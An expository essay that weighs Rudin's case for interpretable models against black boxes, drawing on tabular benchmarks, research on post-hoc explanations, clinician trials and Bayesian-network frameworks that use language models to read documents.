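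1. The data are finite and the outcomes noisy, so differences between models are small and hard to measure.
2. Many different models therefore come close to the best.
3. If there are enough of these, some will have simpler models close by that are also good.
4. At least one good model is therefore probably simple enough to read.

In 2018 she presented this as a conjecture. She has since developed it with Lesia Semenova, Ronald Parr and others, and some steps are now better supported than the rest.

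The simplest kind of noise, which reverses outcomes at random, narrows the gap between models' error rates. Suppose two models get 5% and 10% of cases wrong, and then chance reverses 30% of the outcomes. Their error rates become 32% and 34%, so the gap shrinks from five points to two. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the first model's error rate also rises, from 0.7 to 1.5 points. Rudin adds that analysts respond to poor test results by switching to simpler classes of model, in which a larger fraction of models are about equally good. That is sensible practice, but no theorem guarantees that analysts will follow it.

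For some kinds of model, including sparse decision trees, researchers can now list the whole Rashomon set, meaning every model of that kind whose accuracy is close to the best. Rudin reports that many different models perform similarly on a wide variety of data sets.

The third step is proved under two conditions. The first is that the Rashomon set includes a complex model and all models within some distance δ of it. The second is that every complex model has a simpler one within δ. The simpler model near that complex model must then be in the Rashomon set too. If the set contains several such groups that don't overlap, each contains its own simple model.

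The fourth step is still a conjecture for any particular data set, because the Rashomon set may be too small to meet the first condition. In the proof, a "simple" model is only one from a simpler class, such as polynomials of a lower degree, and a loan officer might not be able to read it. The simple model is also only guaranteed to be within the chosen margin of the best model, so if the margin is two percentage points, it could be two points less accurate.

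One testable prediction is that interpretable models lose little accuracy where outcomes are noisy, but may lose a lot where the features almost determine the outcome.

### Readable models on current benchmarks

The readable models that do best in current tests are additive models. For a loan, such a model has the form

log-odds of repayment = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(age) + …,

where each f is a curve that the analyst can plot. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Rudin now considers that too simple for most problems. The risk of re-arrest, for example, falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line can't represent. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns the curves from data and can add terms for pairs of features.

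*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 data sets selected by hand from 1,053. The models included EBMs, linear models, boosted trees and tabular foundation models. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Tabular foundation models are pretrained neural networks that can make predictions for a new table without retraining.

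The results below are a selection. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one, so higher is better. The last three rows show RMSE, the typical size of the error, so lower is better.

| Data set | Linear | EBM | Boosted trees | Best of the 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit (AUC) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
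| Give Me Some Credit (AUC) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Credit card default (AUC) | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Amazon employee access (AUC) | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| Contaminated hazelnut spread (AUC) | 0.951 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.992 |
| Health insurance costs (RMSE) | 6,085 | 4,500 | 4,518 | 4,499 |
| Diamond prices (RMSE) | 1,143 | 614 | 521 | 510 |
| Airfoil noise (RMSE) | 4.75 | 1.96 | 1.33 | 1.07 |

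On the three credit data sets, the EBM came within 0.005 of the best model. On FICO's data, it would correctly rank 799 of 1,000 pairs of good and bad borrowers, compared with 801 for the best model. The result of the 2018 competition has therefore held up well for additive models. Linear models trailed by 0.015 to 0.043 on these data sets, so the version of Rudin's claim that mentions logistic regression is less well supported, at least without preprocessing.

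The gaps are much larger for airfoil noise, which depends on physical laws, and for diamond prices. The EBM's typical error for airfoil noise was 1.8 times the best model's. For the hazelnut spread, the best model ranked 8 pairs in 1,000 wrongly, against 25 for the EBM. This roughly matches what Rudin's theory implies. The Amazon data, which consist entirely of categories, are harder to reconcile with it, because the best boosted-tree program beat the EBM by 0.042. These categories may not be "meaningful features" in Rudin's sense, but many organizations have data like this.

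TabArena has two limitations as a test of Rudin's claim. Every EBM score comes from averaging the predictions of eight copies of the model, so a single readable EBM might do slightly worse. Erickson and colleagues also did no feature engineering, which they say could change the ranking. Rudin objects to such comparisons on fixed data because an analyst who understands a model can use it to improve the data.

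### The newest black boxes

Black boxes have improved a lot since then. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reprint TabArena's leaderboard as it stood at the end of October 2026:

| Method | Type | Elo rating | Average error gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
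| EBM | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Linear | 988 | 33.8% |

Elo ratings depend on how often one method beats another, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning ten times out of eleven. By these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 70% of data sets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98%. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error is on each data set, as a percentage of the listed method's error.

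In June 2025 the EBM's average gap on the same 51 data sets was 14.4% and CatBoost's was 7.6%. Both gaps have grown because the best models have improved. CatBoost's accuracy is now closer to the EBM's than to that of the leading foundation models, so a bank that uses boosted trees would probably lose less accuracy by switching to an EBM than it already loses by not using a foundation model.

In one of the stronger statements on this question, Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems, because they can't. The 98% chance of winning is evidence against that if most of the 51 data sets count as noisy. However, a win counts the same whatever its margin, and percentage gaps are largest where every method is nearly perfect. On the hazelnut data, for example, a difference of 0.017 in AUC is a 68% gap in error.

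Differences in plain accuracy are easier to interpret, though estimates vary. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models typically beat boosted trees by two to four percentage points. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that the gains on four data sets were typically less than one point, and on one of them a foundation model was 1.7 points worse. Both papers predate the current leading models. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the variant TabPFN-3.5-Thinking ranked first on TabArena overall and on each of four subsets.

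A bank also has to predict how future borrowers will behave, which TabArena does not test because it splits its data at random. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 data sets, includes tests on later periods and new groups. Cheng and colleagues' figures for its 98 classification data sets imply that a linear model would beat CatBoost about 22% of the time. BeyondArena's list of methods does not include EBMs.

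TabArena also leaves out optimized sparse trees and short rule lists, the models that are easiest to read. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, but no black boxes. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were clearly best at predicting numbers, and linear models were near the bottom. In yes/no classification, the EBM had only a slight advantage, and the results of the other methods, including optimized sparse trees, mostly overlapped. Only naive Bayes did poorly on most data sets.

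These results suggest that a small tree often loses little accuracy in classification, since it does about as well as an EBM, and an EBM can do about as well as boosted trees. But the two benchmarks use different data, and neither includes a direct comparison between a sparse tree and a 2026 foundation model. An EBM with 24 features also takes much more reading than three rules, because it has at least 24 curves.

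### Images and text

Rudin treats images and language separately because their labels have little noise. For example, the correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair". Complex neural networks have an advantage on such problems, and the Rashomon argument is weaker because fewer models come close to the best.

For images, Rudin relies on prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with stored examples. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues built them by adding a layer to the end of an ordinary network. During training, this layer learns typical parts for each class, such as the head of a blue jay. Rudin reports that these networks are harder to train but about as accurate as the same networks without the extra layer.

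That is an achievement, but the loss of accuracy may be small partly because only the last step has to be readable, and the earlier layers are still an ordinary deep network.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) did something similar for tables in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*. They changed the last layer of tabular foundation models so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of training cases. On 55 data sets, the changed models performed on par with existing foundation models. A loan officer could see which past borrowers influenced a prediction and by how much, though a neural network still computes the weights. The researchers also use perplexity to measure how widely the weights are spread. If they are spread evenly over ten borrowers, the perplexity is 10 and someone could look through all ten cases, but a perplexity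 of 500 would mean too many to check.

Rudin gives no comparable example for text. The New York project suggests a partial solution. Its data included typed trouble tickets, and its most accurate predictors were sparse models with meaningful features. This approach works if a few columns can capture what matters in the text.

The type of data also doesn't fully determine how noisy a problem is. Whether an X-ray shows a fracture usually has a definite answer, but whether the patient will be alive in five years does not. A simple model might predict survival about as well as a complex one if someone could first turn the image into meaningful features.

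### When one percentage point matters

A small average loss in accuracy can still be serious. If a hospital system screens a million patients, a model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 10,000 more mistakes. A finding of "no significant difference" is little reassurance if the test was too small to detect a gap that size.

Rudin replies that differences between algorithms are often smaller than the gains from understanding the results and improving the data. In New York, power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped her team correct the data set and refine the problem. The process also exposed false assumptions about where the data came from. She concludes that interpretability led to better accuracy overall.

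This is plausible, but she gives no figure for the improvement, and no second team worked on the same problem with only a black box. A team could also combine the two approaches by using a readable model to find errors in the data, correcting them, and then training a black box on the corrected data. In New York this would apparently have gained nothing, because complex methods did no better than logistic regression whatever the team tried, though it might gain a lot on a less noisy problem.

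Her reply is stronger when nobody has examined the accuracy figures. The X-ray network that used the word "portable" could do well on test images from the same hospitals but fail on images from new equipment. A hospital choosing between two models should therefore train both on the corrected data and test them on patients from other hospitals. If the black box still makes fewer mistakes, its advantage is probably real, and even Rudin's proposed ban would allow the hospital to use it.

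## Can a post-hoc explanation still be worth having?

A hospital that keeps a black box model because it makes fewer mistakes must still decide whether to explain the model's outputs to doctors. Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched everything the black box computes could replace it. Any other explanation must differ from the black box somewhere.

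Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns this into a theorem by measuring a model's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes it. Two models that give the same output for every input have the same shortest program, so an explanation with a shorter program than the model's must give a different output for at least one input. This result is true but weak, because it guarantees only one such input, which might describe a patient who will never exist.

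A model can also be much simpler than it looks. The loan network's decisions, for example, fit in a two-question diagram. When an explanation is that good, the fidelity argument implies that the bank has found an interpretable replacement for the network.

### Right outputs, wrong reasons

Rudin also worries about explanations that match a black box's outputs but use different features. Her example is a black box that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, but not race. Both features are correlated with race in her data, so a surrogate (a simpler model fitted to the black box's outputs) could reproduce most of the predictions using race. The explanation would then be that the black box predicts a defendant's re-arrest because he is black, which is false.

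The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a high income and rejects everyone else. In the loan network, a surrogate that approves everyone with a steady job agrees with the bank in 0.7 · 0.8 + 0.3 · 0.8 = 80% of cases, although the bank never looks at jobs.

Rudin thinks that the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, the secret risk score, of racial bias. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, and race still had an effect after the model accounted for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be non-linear. If scores fall steeply with age among the young and then level off, a straight line underestimates the scores of the youngest people. If one racial group has more very young defendants, the linear model's coefficient for race can compensate for that error.

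Rudin prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions". That seems right, and a summary can still be useful. If a tool gives one racial group higher scores on average, courts should know, whether or not race is an input. But they can't infer from the summary how the tool calculates its scores.

### True without being complete

The fidelity argument applies to explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but many have a narrower aim. In the loan network, "High income is enough for approval" is true of every case the rule covers, but the rule couldn't replace the network because it gives no decision for people with low incomes. An explanation can therefore differ from the model by leaving things out, without being false. Rao also shows that an explanation for one region of cases can be accurate there and much simpler than an explanation of the whole model.

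Rudin adds that users can't trust any of a surrogate's explanations if they don't know which ones are wrong. A bank can partly solve this by running the surrogate and the black box on the same applicant and discarding the explanation if their outputs differ. But this check misses cases like the steady-job surrogate, which often gives the same output as the black box for the wrong reason.

An incomplete explanation can also be enough to reject a model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, in which a priest's visit was a strong sign that the patient would soon die. A doctor who learns this can tell, without understanding the rest of the model, that its predictions may fail if visiting habits change.

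### What an explanation rules out

A true explanation can also be nearly uninformative. "Your score depends on the information you gave us" is true of almost any lending model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of informativeness. It starts with the set of functions that the model might be, given what the applicant knows about it. The decision in her case rules out some of them. The explanation is informative if it makes the remaining set less complex.

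They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw n random cases x₁, …, xₙ, and flip a coin for each to get a label σ of +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of a set F is the average, over many such draws, of

max over f in F of (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) / n.

For functions with outputs of +1 and −1, it is 1 if the set can match any labels and 0 if the set contains only one function.

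Suppose a bank records only whether income and debt are high or low, which gives four equally common kinds of applicant. It may approve (+1) or refuse (−1) each kind, so there are 16 possible models. An applicant with low income and high debt learns that the bank refuses her, which leaves eight. To find the complexity of these eight, we draw an applicant at random, flip a coin to choose a label of +1 or −1, and average the highest product of label and output that any of the models achieves. For her kind, all eight models output −1, so the product averages 0. For each of the other three kinds, some model always matches the label, so the product is 1. The complexity is therefore 3/4. If the bank adds that it would have approved her with low debt, the decision is fixed for two kinds of applicant and the complexity falls to 1/2, so the counterfactual is informative.

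When income and debt are measured in dollars, the same counterfactual determines the decision only at one exact point, and a randomly drawn applicant has no chance of being at that point. If the model could be any continuous function, the bank might still refuse someone with a dollar less debt. The complexity stays the same, so the counterfactual is not informative.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four common types of explanation. A differentiable function has a slope at every point. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes/no questions, and its depth is the largest number of questions used for any one case.

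| Explanation | Example | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | "Each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.02 to your score" | any differentiable function | slope and curvature have known limits |
| Counterfactual | "We would have approved you with a balance of $14,000" | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the slope does and the bank gives the new score |
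| SHAP values | "Low income lowered your score by 0.26" | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | "We approve 95% of applicants with incomes above $40,000" | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the figure is 100% |

A limit on the slope alone does not make a gradient explanation informative. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.60 and rises by 0.02 per extra $1,000 of income. If she knows only that the slope never exceeds 0.03 in either direction, her score with $10,000 more could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.90, whatever the slope is now. If she also knows that the slope changes by at most 0.001 per $1,000, the score must be between 0.75 and 0.85. Günther and colleagues show that, if the slope has a limit everywhere, the bank only has to guarantee that the gradient changes slowly within some distance of her case, not across the whole model.

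SHAP gives each feature a share of the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. To calculate a feature's share, it fixes some of the other features at the applicant's values, averages the score over the rest, and measures how much the result changes when it fixes this feature too. The share is a weighted average of these changes over all choices of which features to fix first. In the loan network, the average probability of repayment is 0.757, and an applicant with low income and high debt has a probability of 0.3. SHAP assigns 0.2635 of the 0.457 difference to income and 0.1935 to debt.

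Her SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with her. In a tree of unlimited depth, anyone who shares none can fall in a tiny box of their own and get any decision without changing her SHAP values. Günther and colleagues prove the same for additive models whose curves can have any number of steps. In those models, each SHAP value is the height of one curve at one point, relative to that curve's average. A plot shows the rest of the curve, which is a good reason to publish the plots.

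An anchor is a rule together with its precision, the share of cases covered by the rule that receive the same decision. An anchor with 100% precision is informative for any model because it fixes the decision for a whole region. The sufficient reasons that Shih and colleagues computed for Bayesian networks have this property. A counterfactual is also informative for any model if the bank guarantees that no smaller change would have flipped the decision. But most programs stop when they find a nearby case with a different decision, without any guarantee about the cases in between.

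Günther and colleagues conclude that without such guarantees people can't deduce any "tangible information" from these explanations, and they doubt that the explanations would be suitable under the EU's AI Act. This goes too far, because an explanation can fail their test and still tell people something useful. An anchor with 95% precision fails because a deep enough tree could still give any decision to any finite set of applicants. But an applicant drawn at random from the people the anchor covers has a 95% chance of approval, which most people would want to know. The test misses this because it considers only what an explanation rules out. It also doesn't measure how much information an explanation gives, as Günther and colleagues acknowledge.

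The bank should still check a range of balances instead of one before it tells an applicant that $14,000 would have been enough.

### The defence of imperfect explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept that these explanations only approximate what a black box does, but argue that doctors can benefit from them in three ways:

- **Functional understanding:** doctors can better predict how the output would change if the patient's data changed. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations improved this ability.
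- **Accuracy:** doctors and AI together can make fewer mistakes.
- **Justification:** doctors can give better reasons for following or overruling the AI, especially if they also know how its developers built and tested it.

They point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either, and that scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false. The comparison with science is helpful but incomplete, because an engineer who ignores air resistance usually knows when that is safe, while a doctor looking at a surrogate model usually doesn't know where it fails.

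Justification seems the weakest of the three benefits. In the preprint *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who says he rejected a proposal for lack of money but actually did so because he was worried about his own role. Lack of money is a good reason, but finding the money wouldn't change his decision. A refused borrower faces the same problem if she acts on an explanation that doesn't match the bank's model.

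### Checking the X-ray trial

As evidence on accuracy, Hatherley and colleagues rely on a trial from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In this trial, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had them. Everyone saw an AI system's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the score. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on X-rays with and without lesions, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with heatmaps, a statistically significant gain of 4.7 percentage points.

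Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions in both groups, with and without heatmaps. The whole gain came from the 43 X-rays without lesions, where, judging by the figures, each radiologist raised about 10 false alarms with heatmaps and 14 without. This reduction could spare healthy patients further scans.

The radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong outputs, compared with 57.7% for those without. Hatherley and colleagues also quote the opposite conclusion, that experts with heatmaps were "more likely to overrule" the AI when it was wrong. The radiologists with heatmaps also followed more of the correct outputs (82.1% against 72.4%), so they agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. This raised their accuracy because the AI was wrong on only about five of the 50 images. If these rates held elsewhere, heatmaps would increase the number of correct answers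 where the AI is right more than 42% of the time and reduce it where the AI is right less often, for example with a type of patient that it systematically misjudges.

The quoted conclusion does fit the other half of the study, in which 48 Siemens factory workers inspected circuit boards. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's errors, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. When a heatmap highlights a spot on a circuit board, a worker can see whether a component is missing, but a shadow on a lung is probably harder to judge even when pointed out. In both cases the heatmap can help without showing how the AI uses that part of the image, which supports Hatherley and colleagues' main claim.

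### Other trials

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested what happens when the AI is systematically biased. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a trial with 76 dermatologists. The table gives balanced accuracy for the first three tasks and plain accuracy for the others:

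| Task | AI without explanations | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Lung lesions | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Melanoma | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Respiratory failure, standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the biased AI, the explanations made no significant difference, although the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The explanations should have been a clear warning because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

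Averages also hide differences between people. In the melanoma trial, 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

Reviews disagree on whether explanations help overall. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations improved performance in five of 13 medical studies, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies, but some of these seem to measure the AI and its explanations together. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports both positive and negative effects of explainability. Beyond medicine, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) found no significant effect of explanations across 106 experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis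 that updates itself, found in October 2026 that people gained more from AI that gave explanations (p = 0.002). Experiments with and without explanations may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a trial that randomly assigns explanations.

One likely reason for the mixed results is that some explanations add nothing people couldn't see for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments. All three types of explanation helped people spot deceptive texts, but explanations hardly improved their judgements of whether a text was positive or negative, where they added little information that people lacked. Feedback may matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that in the few studies where people learned whether they had been right, humans and AI together tended to beat either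 alone, especially when the AI gave explanations.

Newer explanations written by language models have not solved the problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw an AI's prediction and then an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, the share of right answers was 33.67% both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was correct, the share fell slightly, from 64.81% to 62.04%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that 30% of participants who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. That share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations designed to persuade.

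Explanations can also encourage over-reliance. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Mor Vered and coauthors in which explanations did not reduce people's tendency to defer to the AI, and in some cases increased it. Hatherley and colleagues suggest countering this by requiring doctors to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's.

### Testing instead of explaining

Some researchers think tested reliability matters more than insight, whether that insight comes from an interpretable model or from an explanation. *To explain or not to explain?* summarizes their view that a doctor can reasonably use information from a trustworthy source without knowing how the source produced it, as long as someone has shown that the information is accurate enough.

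The trial by Jabbour and colleagues gives this view some support. Without explanations, clinicians were 14.2 percentage points more accurate with the standard AI than with the biased one. Adding explanations changed their accuracy by only 1.5 points with the standard AI and 2.3 with the biased one. A hospital would have improved accuracy far more by not using the biased AI than by explaining it.

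But a test covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. The intensive-care model could have passed every test at a hospital where priests keep visiting dying patients. To see the danger, someone had to look at the features the model used. Explanations can help testers find such shortcuts, though Hatherley and colleagues cite a study suggesting that they may miss shortcuts nobody already suspects. An explanation that reveals no shortcut therefore doesn't replace a test at another hospital.

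Reliability is also not enough for a borrower who wants to contest a refusal. Even if the bank's model is right 95% of the time, she wants to know whether it was right about her.

### People who could see the model and still missed its mistakes

People also have problems using readable models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were practically the same.

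People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have been more accurate if they had.

The more worrying result concerned unusual apartments. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients corrected this error less than people who saw a black box, even though the bathroom coefficient was on their screen. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

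Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail kept people from noticing the odd apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who were shown its coefficients corrected its errors better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of transparency practically disappeared.

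A density model could produce such notes automatically. One bedroom is common and three bathrooms may not be rare, but the combination is very unlikely, so the model would give it a low log-likelihood. A Bayesian network could also show that the improbable part is the number of bathrooms given the number of bedrooms. This would probably help a loan officer more than seeing the entire graph for every applicant.

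The participants were members of the public, and each saw only a few apartments, so the experiments don't show that experts would miss a bad coefficient if they had time to study the model before anyone used it. Much of the benefit Rudin claims for readable models comes from studying them before use, as when engineers in New York corrected the data on the power grid. The results are stronger evidence against expecting a judge or loan officer to catch a readable model's mistakes during a busy day.

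### A Bayesian network fitted to a black box

A bank could try to get the benefits of a readable graph while keeping its black box. It could have the black box score thousands of applicants, then fit a Bayesian network to their features and the resulting decisions. This network is a surrogate, so it has the same fidelity problem as any other post-hoc explanation. The arrows into its decision node may not show what the black box uses, and a sufficient reason computed from the network guarantees only the network's decision, which may differ from the black box's.

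Race or job status can also enter such a graph by mistake, because broad categories create false dependencies. Suppose the black box approves everyone who earns more than $60,000, while the network records only whether income is above $50,000. If people with steady jobs are more likely than others in the above-$50,000 group to earn over $60,000, the network needs an arrow from job status to decision, although the black box never uses job status.

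Unlike someone who studies real borrowers, the bank can run the black box on any case it likes. If it generates artificial applicants whose jobs are unrelated to their incomes, the false arrow disappears, unless a chance pattern produces it. But many of these applicants would be unlike any real person, and the network would no longer describe the actual population, so the bank couldn't use it to judge which counterfactuals are plausible.

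Fitting the network to borrowers' features alone doesn't explain the black box either, because the graph would be the same whatever the black box computed. Günther and colleagues call such an explanation trivial. In the path searches described earlier, such a network can help choose among counterfactuals, but the information about the black box comes from running each counterfactual through it.

A surrogate network is most useful for suggesting hypotheses to test. If it has an arrow from job to decision, the bank can change only the job in a sample of applications and see whether the black box's decisions change. If the surrogate agrees with the black box in almost every case, the bank should also test how well the surrogate predicts repayment, because it may be good enough to replace the black box.

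## Does the argument still apply when a language model reads the case?

An application for benefits may consist of letters, bank statements and an employer's reference, and much of what a hospital knows about a patient is in doctors' notes. Someone has to read these documents before a rule list or an additive model can use the information in them. Increasingly, this is done by a large language model, a neural network with billions of weights that learns by predicting text. Rudin made her argument for tables with meaningful features, where a readable model can replace the black box, but a decision tree can't replace a model that reads free text.

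Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but argues that many fields no longer have a choice between a black box and an interpretable model. This seems right about reading documents but overstated about making decisions. Once a language model has extracted the facts, they form a row in a table, and Rudin's argument applies to whatever model uses that row to make the decision.

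### The Glassbox framework

Leonelli's proposal, the Glassbox framework, keeps the language model as a reader but lets a Bayesian network do the reasoning. Experts or a legal authority specify the network in advance, including its variables, arrows and probabilities. A case then goes through these steps:

1. A language model reads the documents and proposes a value for each variable.
2. The network combines these values with its own probabilities and flags any that fit badly together.
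3. If there is a conflict, the program asks the language model to read the documents again, with a question about the doubtful fact only.
4. Once the values are consistent, the network calculates the probability of each outcome.
5. A language model puts the result into words, and the program stores the whole calculation for appeals and audits.

Leonelli's example is a hypothetical benefit application. On the first reading, the language model is confident that the applicant is unemployed but also finds weak signs of a regular income. The network has an arrow from employment to income, so it flags the combination. The second reading concentrates on evidence of income, such as bank statements and freelance contracts, and finds none:

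| Variable | Language model's reading | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Unemployed | 0.91 |
| Income | Unclear at first, then "not received" | 0.83 |
| Residency | Confirmed resident | 0.97 |
| Contributions | 18 months confirmed | 0.88 |
| Eligible for the benefit | None (the network infers this) | 0.87 |

These probabilities are illustrative, and Leonelli has not built the system. They could not come from a network in which the law requires all four conditions, because the probability that all four hold can't exceed 0.83, the probability of the least likely one.

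In the example, an applicant who disagrees with the contribution record can still challenge that one entry with her payslips, and an auditor can check whether the four conditions match the current law. If a language model had made the whole assessment, neither could tell which condition had decided the case.

On the second reading, though, the program may remove a true fact, because it keeps asking until the facts look typical. Some unemployed people do have an income, for example from rent. Leonelli acknowledges that there is no formal rule yet for when the facts are consistent enough to stop asking.

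### Why extracted facts should count as uncertain

In the loan network, 30% of borrowers have no steady job. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's letter and labels her as having none. Leonelli recommends entering this label as virtual evidence, a method introduced by Judea Pearl, which shifts the probability that she has no steady job without setting it to 1. The size of the shift depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the model gives this label when it is true than when it is false. Entering the label as hard evidence would set the probability to 1, so the program would treat every misreading as fact when making the decision.

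If the model reports "no steady job" for 90% of applicants without one and 10% of applicants with one, the ratio is 9. The odds become

(0.3 / 0.7) · 9 = 3.86,

which is a probability of 0.79. Her probability of repayment is then 0.65, compared with 0.61 under hard evidence.

How much the report counts also depends on the rest of her file. Only 9.7% of borrowers with a high income lack a steady job, so if the bank has already verified that her income is high, the same report raises the probability that she lacks a steady job to just 0.49. Hard evidence would raise it to 1 in both cases.

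The likelihood ratio is harder to determine. A language model's stated confidence is not a likelihood ratio, and Leonelli considers converting one to the other an open problem. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (Rabaey, Tench and colleagues, 2025) treats a reading with a probability of 0.8 as a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With a prior of 0.3, this gives a posterior probability of 0.63. But if the classifier's 0.8 already reflects the fact that only 30% of cases have the feature, a ratio of 4 counts that low base rate twice. The correct ratio is then 9.3, which keeps the probability at 0.8.

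A bank could avoid this by having people label a few hundred letters and counting how often the model gets each fact right. It should also not treat a second reading by the same model as independent evidence. Doing so would multiply the odds by 9 again and raise the probability from 0.79 to 0.97, even though a model that misreads a sentence once may well misread it again.

Rabaey and colleagues tested virtual evidence on 10,000 simulated patient records, using a network whose structure experts had drawn. A neural classifier looked for symptoms in the doctor's note, and the network combined the classifier's output with evidence from the patient's diagnoses and other recorded conditions. With the most training data, adding the network raised average precision for detecting pain (a ranking score with a maximum of 1) from 0.861 to 0.883. When the researchers randomly deleted about half of the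 sentences describing symptoms from the test notes, adding the network raised it from 0.752 to 0.787.

The method did badly when a patient had pain that the note didn't mention. The classifier gave a high probability of no pain, which outweighed the network's estimate. On these cases, the average squared error was 0.595 for the network alone, 0.867 for the classifier alone and 0.909 for the two together. Rabaey and colleagues added a step that learns from past cases which source to rely on when the two differ, and this reduced the error to 0.868. Virtual evidence therefore protects against a misreading only if the ratio is realistic. The network also had the same structure as the process that generated the records, an advantage that no real hospital would have.

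### Systems that researchers have tested

*MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) presents a diagnostic system that comes close to Leonelli's division of labor. A language model turns a patient's answers into values, each with one of five confidence levels, and phrases the next question. A Bayesian module updates the probabilities of the diseases, chooses the question that should be most informative, and gives no diagnosis if none is probable enough. The module uses a simple graph in which the disease is the only parent of every symptom.

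In other systems, the language model also builds the network. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) had a model list the factors that might affect a decision and rate combinations of them from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A program then fitted the network's probabilities to these ratings. For each new case, the model decides which factors the description implies, and BIRD enters them as hard evidence.

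*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) generates many more factors and has the model propose hidden common causes, so that related factors don't all count as separate evidence. *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to build a medical network from a small set of patient notes and web pages from sources such as the UK's National Health Service. The network guides the questions, but a language model makes the final diagnosis.

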